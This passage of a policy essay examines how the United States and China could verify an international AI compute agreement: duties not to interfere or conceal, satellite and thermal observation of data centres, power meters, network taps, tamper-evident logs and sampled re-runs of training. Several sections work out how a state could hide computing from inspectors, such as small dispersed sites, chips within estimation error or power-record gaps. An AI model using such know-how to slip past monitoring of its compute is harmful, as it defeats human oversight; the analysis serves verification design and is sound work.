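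This is also the hardest of the duties to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They expect intelligence services to notice a large secret effort, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

### Other proposals

Miotti's earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relies on self-reporting. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose. Article V obliges states to report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. The parties also "recognize" that the reporting procedure must make it possible to detect secret facilities, and they promise to negotiate a protocol for investigations by independent evaluators.

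Article V of Miotti's draft contains neither a non-interference duty nor a non-concealment duty. A party would break the article by leaving a data centre off its list. If it listed the data centre and then jammed another party's satellite, the other party could complain only that it was undermining the purpose of the treaty. The draft lacks these duties partly because it leaves verification to an international agency that the parties would still have to create.

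Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing a joint US–Chinese regime that is supposed to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a scenario in which the American government makes only good choices and other countries behave realistically. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and put them all in licensed data centres that both could audit. The technology for monitoring those sites would need another one to two years of development.

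MIRI's draft forbids hiding chips, whereas Plan A aims to ensure that a state would gain little by hiding a few. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating state would hide the other 1.5% and use them to build a military AI, and calculates that the state would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage that way.

How reassuring 1.5% is depends on what the agreement limits. To take a round number, suppose B has 10 million H100-equivalents and hides 150,000 of them:

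150,000 × 8.6 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day

If B could use them together, it could complete about 13 runs a day at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would more likely be in scattered groups and accomplish much less, but even a small fraction of that capacity would defeat MIRI's agreement. Plan A can accept the leftover capacity because it aims to slow AI development to a manageable pace, not halt it. A strict limit therefore needs a much stronger duty not to conceal than a loose limit does.

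In September 2026 two participants in a long-running US–Chinese expert dialogue published proposals on AI risks, which The Straits Times summarised in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In nuclear affairs "safeguards" usually means inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but these proposals deal with the use of AI in a conflict. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI systems deciding by themselves to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

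Sisson's reasoning does bear on cyber NTM. She warned that a country attacked by an autonomous system might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. B would have the same difficulty with a program A had planted to count chips, especially if B found it during a crisis.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would protect | Who would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap draft (2023) | States that join | Self-reporting of hardware, and whistleblowers | An international agency and independent evaluators, both still to be negotiated |
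| MIRI draft (2025) | States that join, led by the US and China | NTM, declarations of chips, and whistleblowers | Each party with its own NTM, the Technical Body, and separate US and Chinese verification efforts |
| Plan A (2026) | The US and China, which would then control chip makers and data centres | Mutual audits | American and Chinese auditors |
| Sisson and Jiang (2026) | The US and China | Nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure | Each government, with a hotline for incidents |

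*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a research paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the United States and China could turn goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that these methods differ in maturity. The paper is not a draft agreement and binds nobody, but it shows that researchers in both countries are willing to discuss verification together in public.

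### What the two governments have said

Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have taken a position on a non-interference or non-concealment duty for AI computing. Their official talks on AI lapsed after one meeting in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

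The American and Chinese statements that followed the September summit are vague about the content of the two countries' AI dialogue. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both. The American statement gave the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement spoke of continuing to exchange views, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, and the article notes that the arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement.

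Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, came closest to the subject when he described the purpose of the proposed dialogue as a move from opacity to "more transparency". A government that shares information voluntarily can stop when it likes, so War on the Rocks classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures can expand, as when the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 led in 1987 to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which took on cyber incidents in 2013. If the AI incident channel starts working, it could eventually handle questions about a sensor that has stopped transmitting, much as the Standing Consultative Commission dealt with unintended interference.

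### Objections and replies

A War on the Rocks article questions whether AI arms control is feasible. It argues that the great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired, that cheating would be hard to detect because AI has so many civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to reveal what their systems can do. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing, but think it would appear if leaders understood the danger. On detection, they reply that governments can find and count AI chips.

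Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then make yearly confidential reports on the location and capacity of their data centres, and only then negotiate limits. In the meantime, they urge governments not to build covert data centres. This amounts to a non-concealment duty without a treaty, and it would depend almost entirely on goodwill because nobody would be checking compliance.

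The AI Futures Project argues that China would gain from an agreement because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. That makes China's consent more plausible but America's less so. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their own draft, and Plan A avoids the problem by assuming a wise American president.

Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, which some critics would accept because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back. This is a good argument for a non-concealment duty, but the duty has limits, since a promise will not reassure a government that suspects its rival of hiding chips.

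Even people who favour limits on computing criticise the restrictions on research, and Scher and colleagues say they are not happy about them either. They defend the restrictions because algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would let 1,400 chips do the work of 10,000, and inspectors might learn of it only afterwards. The argument is sound, but it justifies restricting research only if someone can detect violations, and detection is the weakest part of the scheme.

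Tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored sites could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and propose to reduce it with narrow legal powers and multilateral controls. They think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This will not persuade readers who doubt that superintelligence is near, since they see the surveillance as a certain harm and the benefit as speculative.

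Any such agreement may collapse. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the greatest danger of moving too slowly under Plan A, and concludes that the parties should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two. MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, but a state may leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, so a government preparing to leave would have a strong reason to hide chips, possibly well before it gave notice.

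## What can be observed from outside a data centre, and what would count as hiding it?

Outsiders can roughly measure the largest AI data centres and can often tell whether they are running, but they cannot directly count the chips or see what the chips are computing. These limits narrow the non-concealment duty, because a state can breach it only by hiding something that another party could otherwise have observed.

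The research organisation Epoch AI runs a public database of AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media and then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and the nearby substation that connects it to the grid. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

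It is harder to find a site without such a tip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centres, because even a very large one may look like any other industrial building. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The remainder is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States. But 46% is far below the 98.5% of chips that, according to Plan A, two governments would find with the help of customer records.

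### From cooling fans to chips

Because a data centre has to shed its power as heat, the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI's model estimates cooling capacity from the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which allows a check (a "ton" here is a unit of cooling):

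- 144,480 ÷ 3 gallons per minute per ton = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts per ton ≈ 212 MW

The next step is to find the *IT power*, the power that the computing equipment uses. Cooling capacity is between the IT power and the power of the whole facility, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. For Google, Epoch AI normally assumes that the whole facility uses 1.2 times the IT power at its peak, so this building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 MW. Dividing the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips.

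Photographs do not show which chips are inside, however. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the chips the owner had acquired about three months earlier, and a wrong guess can distort the estimate of computing capacity more than a miscounted fan. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. A building that went from the first efficiency to the second could do nearly three times as much computing with the same fans outside.

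Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate. But the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, and Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

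In the worst error Epoch AI describes, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. They caught the error, but a government that made a smaller mistake of this kind about a rival's data centre might not notice it and might accuse the rival of cheating.

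Suppose B declares 100,000 H100s in one building and A's estimate from photographs matches exactly. With an error factor of 1.4, the true number could easily be from 71,000 to 140,000. B could therefore keep 40,000 undeclared chips in a building that A watches every day, and those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Additional sources reduce this uncertainty. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

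### Is the site running?

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. From these smears, Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was running in June 2025. In March 2026 water vapour hung above that building's cooling towers, while Building 4 showed no vapour and still had a crane over it. By May Building 4's fans were turning and staff had parked outside. In August Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. Its estimates use photographs, a local government announcement and a reported figure for how many of the area's server racks are full.

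Thermal satellites measure heat, so they also work at night. The British company SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images show when a data centre starts operating and how its heat changes with its workload. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. These are a seller's claims, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for further research.

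A thermal image would be most useful for checking a promise that a building is switched off. Even a perfect image would not distinguish training from inference, since both heat the chips. A moderate rise in heat also proves very little. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. In a 150 MW facility, the difference between 60% and 80% is 30 MW, enough for about 20,000 H100s.

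### Power lines, permits and sales records

A large data centre needs a substation and usually high-voltage lines. Scher and colleagues note that a state could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible in satellite images. An existing aluminium smelter would be better cover because it already has the power supply, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all such smelters. An enclosed substation is weak evidence of hiding. Epoch AI finds that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, and operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put them indoors to control the temperature.

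In the United States, companies normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. These permits can reveal a site's plans before much of it is built. But plans change, and the largest sites increasingly have less backup power than they use at their peak. Many governments also publish no permits, and a state with a secret project would be very unlikely to file one where a rival could read it.

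Of these sources, only sales records work well for small sites. Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for international verification down to clusters of 16 H100s. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and of no value for clusters of 100. But a sales record identifies the buyer, who may have moved or resold the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Customs data can help estimate how many chips each country has, as in the database of chip imports listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but they do not show which building the chips are in.

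*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to six main layers of verification, which include security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. This seems right for an agreement that limits training runs. Satellite images would be more useful for an agreement that only limited the number of very large sites.

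### How small must a site be to stay hidden?

Scher and colleagues give the power consumption of one H100 as 700 watts. The rest of the server and other computing equipment need power too. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying chip power by 1.74, a factor based on a newer Nvidia system. Using the same factor for the H100 is only an approximation. A further factor of 1.2 covers cooling and other overheads:

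700 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 1,460 watts

As a rough check, the Federation of American Scientists puts Colossus at 200,000 AI chips and 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. A less efficient operator, with an overhead factor of 1.4, would need about 1.7 kW per chip. The table uses 1.5 kW for today's H100s. Its third column assumes the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, again with 20% added for overheads.

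| H100-equivalents | Facility power with H100s | Facility power at Omaha's projected 2028 efficiency | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of discovery, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | about 50 MW | about 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | about 5 MW | about 28 hours | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | about 0.5 MW | about 12 days | Unclear |

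The judgement about 10,000 chips looks optimistic if it rests on photographs. The Federation of American Scientists confines its study to sites of at least 50–100 MW, because operators can put smaller ones in existing buildings without the usual outward signs. A 15 MW site is well below that. Scher and colleagues may still be right, because intelligence services also have intercepted messages, informants and better cameras than researchers can hire. But nobody has tested their judgement against a state that was trying to hide its data centres.

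A satellite would find little to detect at a site with 1,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* equates one gigawatt with the consumption of around a million American homes, so the 1.5 MW such a site needs would supply about 1,500. A large office building can use that much. Yet 1,000 hidden H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and the operator could then start another run.

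More efficient chips make the problem worse every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing per watt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years. By 2028, 100,000 H100-equivalents might need only about 50 MW, the bottom of the range the Federation of American Scientists studied.

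Horinger's Huawei chips need about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW at Omaha. It would therefore be easier for American analysts to find hidden Huawei chips than for Chinese analysts to find the same capacity in Google's chips. This advantage would disappear if China used smuggled Nvidia chips for its secret project.

### When is an ordinary practice concealment?

Replacing old chips with efficient ones leaves less to observe but hides nothing, so no sensible clause would treat it as concealment. Other practices are more ambiguous. Under the 1972 wording, the test is whether an act was deliberate and whether it impeded verification. Under the later wording, an ordinary purpose also matters, because that is usually why a practice is on the list of exceptions.

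| Practice | Is it deliberate hiding? | Does it impede verification? | Does it have an ordinary purpose? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roof over the servers | Rarely | Slightly | Yes, shelter | Allow |
| New cover over cooling equipment | Often | Yes | Sometimes, such as reducing noise | Forbid unless the owner explains it beforehand |
| On-site generation | Rarely | Slightly | Yes, a faster or more reliable supply | Allow, but require the owner to declare its capacity |
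| Underground siting | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, protection or reuse of old mines | Allow only at declared sites |
| Dispersal over small sites | Sometimes | Yes, severely | Yes, shorter distances to customers | Set a low threshold for declarations |
| False declaration | Yes, unless it is a mistake | Yes | No | Treat as a breach of the duty to declare |

A rule against all enclosed cooling would outlaw existing buildings. Amazon's standard data centre, which was not designed to defeat a treaty, has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as the equipment gets hotter. A new cover over outdoor cooling towers is more suspicious, because it obstructs the large amounts of air that the towers have to draw in and expel. In the earlier example, the roof covered the cooling units and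 the loading dock, so B's explanation about snow is less convincing than it would be for a roof over the servers.

The timing of a roof can also matter. The Federation of American Scientists points out that photographs of a half-built hall may show how many rows of racks it will hold. If B covers a construction site before laying the foundations, A permanently loses that evidence. Builders sometimes do this because of wet or cold weather, so a treaty could allow it if B supplies the floor plan.

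**On-site generation.** A data centre that generates its own electricity keeps that supply out of the power company's records, but the equipment is easy to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a flight commissioned for the purpose showed 35 by April 2025, which the Federation calls a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Most states could not demand a foreign power company's records anyway, so on-site generation deprives them of little evidence and adds equipment they can count by satellite.

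**Underground sites.** Arms control treaties did not treat underground missile silos as concealment, since satellites could see and count their covers. A buried data centre has no standard cover to count, but it must release its heat, and 100,000 H100s would send out 150 MW through vents or cooling water. Companies already run data centres in old mines and bunkers. Governments may also want to protect important data centres from attack, and a security exemption would have to address this. Under SALT II's definition of "deliberate", A would have to show that B went underground to impede verification. A simpler rule would allow underground sites only if B declares the entrances, vents and power capacity in advance.

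**Dispersal.** Companies that answer users' requests often have good reason to spread their chips over several cities, because data then travels a shorter distance. The MIRI draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid declaring them, so A would have to prove that this was the motive. A would not need to prove motive if the declaration threshold were low enough to cover the small sites, but someone would then have to find those sites, mostly through sales records.

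**False declarations.** If B lists a data centre as an aluminium smelter, A's satellites can still photograph it, so it is doubtful whether B has impeded verification by national technical means (NTM), but B has clearly broken a duty to declare its data centres truthfully. Mistakes need separate treatment, because companies often describe their projects inaccurately. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or it may have been advertising. The MIRI draft requires an updated register at least every 90 days, which would give an honest government a regular chance to correct such errors.

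### Researchers, journalists and commercial satellites

Much of this evidence comes from private organisations such as Epoch AI, which NTM clauses do not protect because these organisations are not parties to the treaties. Commercial satellites are a borderline case. The older treaties refer to the NTM at a party's "disposal", so if a party's intelligence service orders a picture from a company, that party can argue that the satellite is part of its NTM at that moment. The argument is much weaker if a newspaper orders the same picture.

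Governments can stop the sale of commercial satellite images by asking the company not to sell them, which is simpler than jamming a satellite. For several days in March 2025, the United States suspended its ally Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying through Maxar (now Vantor). The restrictions of 2026, by contrast, affected the public.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March the American company Planet Labs delayed the release of new images from the region, first by four days and then by two weeks. Vantor also limited access. Both companies said no government had ordered this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold images taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all providers to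 do so. Vantor denied that the government had contacted it, as The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reported.

ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) adds that US law lets the government restrict US-based imagery companies for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Planet Labs could still release pictures case by case. It had resumed its Middle East service by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was again pressing satellite companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones.

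There is no sign that anyone aimed these restrictions at data centres, but the restricted area covered the Gulf states, including Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists had followed construction there with images from Airbus and the European Space Agency, which American licensing law does not cover, so similar work could have continued unless the European suppliers had also withheld images. Planet Labs' restriction would not have breached an NTM clause, because the US government did not interfere with any other state's satellites.

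In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), the head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat explains that a two-week delay in releasing satellite images slows verification and makes early findings less certain. The same delay would hardly matter for a data centre that takes a year or more to build, but an indefinite block could hide the months of construction before the roof goes on.

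Observers nearer the ground face other restrictions. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to judge whether a site is running. Texas makes it an offence, with some exceptions, to fly a drone below 400 feet over a fenced power plant or substation, and large data centres often have one of these. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, without clearly specifying which ones. Researchers may therefore not know whether it is legal to collect information about a Chinese data centre.

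Contracts also keep information private. American developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before naming the company behind a project, and Epoch AI notes that deals to rent computing capacity at a particular site are often secret. The MIRI draft cancels confidentiality agreements only for people who report suspected violations to the coalition or a party. It would not protect an official who told a journalist how much power a site would use.

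### What a clause on independent observation would add

A clause for private observers would first have to name them and the activities it protects. It could read:

> No Party shall prohibit, delay or punish the collection or publication of images and measurements of an AI compute facility by any person who remains outside its boundary and does not enter its networks.

The condition at the end is deliberately narrow. If the clause protected only "lawful" observation, B could outlaw photographing data centres and arrest everyone who did it without breaching the treaty. Drones would need their own rule, such as a minimum height and distance, because they can endanger people and aircraft.

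The clause would also have to apply to a government's dealings with its own companies, including informal requests like the one Planet Labs received. Governments will insist on an exception for war. The parties could limit this exception to a defined area and period, require notice to the other parties, and let the international inspectorate keep receiving the images. Some facts, such as a site's location and power capacity, would need to be public even if a confidentiality agreement covers them, since a right to publish is of little use to someone who cannot get the information.

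The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an environmental treaty with mostly European members, is a partial precedent. It gives the public a right to environmental information and forbids governments from penalising or harassing people for exercising that right, although governments may withhold information to protect national defence or public security. Neither the United States nor China has joined.

Both would have reasons to object to a similar clause for AI. B could fear that A would send spies posing as researchers, and a detailed public map of data centres would help anyone who wanted to attack them. Protecting only observation from outside reduces the risk of spying, because a spy who entered the site or its network would lose the protection. The map adds less risk for the largest sites, which rival governments can probably find without it. For smaller sites the parties could delay publication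 or publish less detail, but independent researchers would then have the least information about the sites that are also hardest to observe by satellite.

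## How could outsiders check the computing inside a data centre?

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, measure its electricity use and network traffic, and re-run a random sample of the work its operator has recorded. By late 2026 researchers had tested several of these methods separately, but no complete system was ready for use against an operator who might cheat.

Suppose B has 10,000 H100s in one facility and declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow this run if the Coalition Technical Body approved and monitored it. B assigns 1,000 chips to the run and declares that it will use the other 9,000 to answer customers' requests.

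- Length of the run: 5 × 10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.8 days
- What the other chips could do in that time: 9,000 × 5.8 × 8.6 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other 9,000 chips therefore have time for four runs at the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A has to check the run that B declared and make sure that the rest of the building was not training anything. Baker and colleagues add the task of ruling out hidden data centres, which equipment inside a declared facility cannot help with.

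### Counting and sealing the chips

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, B's register would list the type, number and location of its chips, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors would compare the register with the racks, then seal the servers so that any opening would be visible. Cameras would watch the racks and doors between visits. These measures aim to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that monitored items were not moved or misused between checks. If there is a gap in the record, the inspectors have to count again, and they may never learn what happened during it.

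The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Servers are harder to keep sealed than stored nuclear material, because technicians have to open them for repairs. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still needs to be designed.

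The access duty would require B to admit the inspectors and let them install the cameras. Breaking a seal or painting over a lens would breach the non-interference duty, and stacking crates where they block a camera's view of a row of racks would breach the non-concealment duty. The MIRI draft also requires B to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and allows inspectors to watch the move.

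### Measuring power and network traffic

Chips use more electricity when they compute, so outsiders could compare the facility's power readings with what the declared jobs should have used. Unexplained consumption would suggest undeclared work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machines' declared capacity. For Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, the fraction was 1.16 in the worst case, which is more than the whole declared capacity. A deliberately deceptive schedule could hide at least 0.41 of declared capacity. The fraction fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work under observed operating conditions.

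These fractions would need to be tested at B's facility. If they held there, B could hide the work of 4,100 H100s from inspectors who had only power readings. That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. At a fraction of 0.059, the same run would take about 20 days, but B could still complete about 18 a year. Power meters are therefore useful for cross-checking other evidence, but are a poor basis for an agreement on their own.

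A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Chips training one model together constantly exchange adjustments to its parameters, while separate groups of chips answering users' requests send each other much less. A could therefore use taps between the servers to check whether the traffic fits the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues think some taps could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

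Neither government would trust a sensor that the other had built alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that taps and meters do not need the most advanced manufacturing. The two sides could make them together in an older factory, or test them without destroying them.

Disconnecting a meter or feeding it false readings would breach the non-interference duty. B would also have to promise that all traffic between its servers passes through the taps, because even a working tap cannot monitor a cable it is not attached to.

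### A record that nobody can change unnoticed

B's system would divide the 5.8-day run into short segments. For each segment, it would store the code, the training data and the model's parameters at the start and end, and send A a hash of these records, which cryptographers call a *commitment*. The hash would not let A reconstruct the model, but A could later use it to detect any change to the records.

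The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives a first outline of a system in which network taps generate the commitments. B keeps the full evidence, and A can later demand a random part of it. B must therefore promise not to delete any evidence, as well as not to alter the log. A would notice an altered segment when it requested that segment, but it could not recover erased data from a hash.

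Keeping everything takes a lot of storage. If the model has 100 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, one copy takes up 200 gigabytes, and saving a copy at the end of each of 10,000 segments would take about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes). The working data needed to resume training would add several times as much. A large data centre could store this much for one run, but probably not for every job indefinitely, so the treaty would have to set a retention period.

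The record also has to show how jobs are connected, because a developer might divide a large run into smaller jobs that each fall below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that a cloud company could probably detect customers doing this. A's task is harder because a cloud company controls its own machines, while A would be relying on records from the operator it suspects.

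### Re-running a sample

Each training step follows from the one before, so a trusted computer can repeat a segment of training using the starting parameters, the code and the data, then check whether the result matches the parameters B recorded for the end. A would choose which segments to check at random, after B has committed to all of them.

Suppose 1% of the recorded segments are false and A checks 300. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so

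chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%.

If the run has 10,000 segments, the 300 checks repeat 3% of it, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s would finish them in less than two days.

| Share of segments that are false | Segments checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
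| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, A needs to check roughly 3 divided by the share of segments that are false. This number hardly depends on how many segments the record contains, so sampling takes much less computing than repeating everything.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the total. One per cent of B's declared run is 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to need reporting under the MIRI draft. But the whole facility can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and 1% of that is enough for three runs at the draft's upper limit. To have a 95% chance of catching a single such run among a year's records, A would need about 940 checks. A treaty should base the sample size on the amount of computing to be detected, because a fixed percentage would be far too lenient at the largest sites.

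The calculation also assumes that a re-run always distinguishes a false segment from an honest one. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so re-running an honest segment can give a slightly different result. If this made one honest segment in a thousand fail, A would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in every 300 checks, so it should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which studies selective re-running for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), describes progress on this problem. One of the systems it cites, Hawkeye, uses an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications that Nvidia chips perform. These multiplications make up most of the computation in training.

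Deciding how many checks are enough is partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it would accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

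B's main duty at this stage is an access duty: to hand over the data for whichever segments A picks. Withholding the data does not interfere with any equipment, so a treaty with only a non-interference clause might not cover it. The agreement should count a segment that B cannot or will not produce as a failed check, since otherwise an operator with a false record would do better to lose it than to present it.

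### Why a perfect sample can miss everything

A draws its sample from B's record, so the sample can't include computing that B never recorded, however many segments A checks. Suppose all 300 segments match, but 1,000 of the chips that B declared for customers were training another model and left no trace in the log. The 95% figure would still be correct, but only for the computing that B recorded.

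A needs other evidence that the record is complete. The chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing the building could have done, and A can roughly estimate how much it did from the power meters and taps. If the recorded jobs account for much less than that estimate, B needs to explain the difference. None of these methods covers chips outside the building, so A has to look for those using satellites, sales records and informants.

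The duty not to alter a log achieves little without a duty to log everything. The log must also record idle time, or B could claim that the data centre was idle during any gap.

### Reporting only the result

B will not want A to see its model, its code or its customers' messages. Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the parties would build and guard together. B would send its encrypted evidence there, and A would send its tests, which it may also want to keep secret. The centre would check the evidence against the earlier commitments, run the tests and release only a result in an agreed form. For B's run, the result might be that all 300 segments matched and that the total was below 10²⁴ FLOP.

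The centre would be the most sensitive building in the scheme, because secrets from both sides would pass through it. The non-interference duty should therefore bind A as well as B. It should forbid A from tampering with the centre to learn more than the agreed result, and B from doing so to get a favourable one. A and B would negotiate separately how much B could withhold to protect its secrets.

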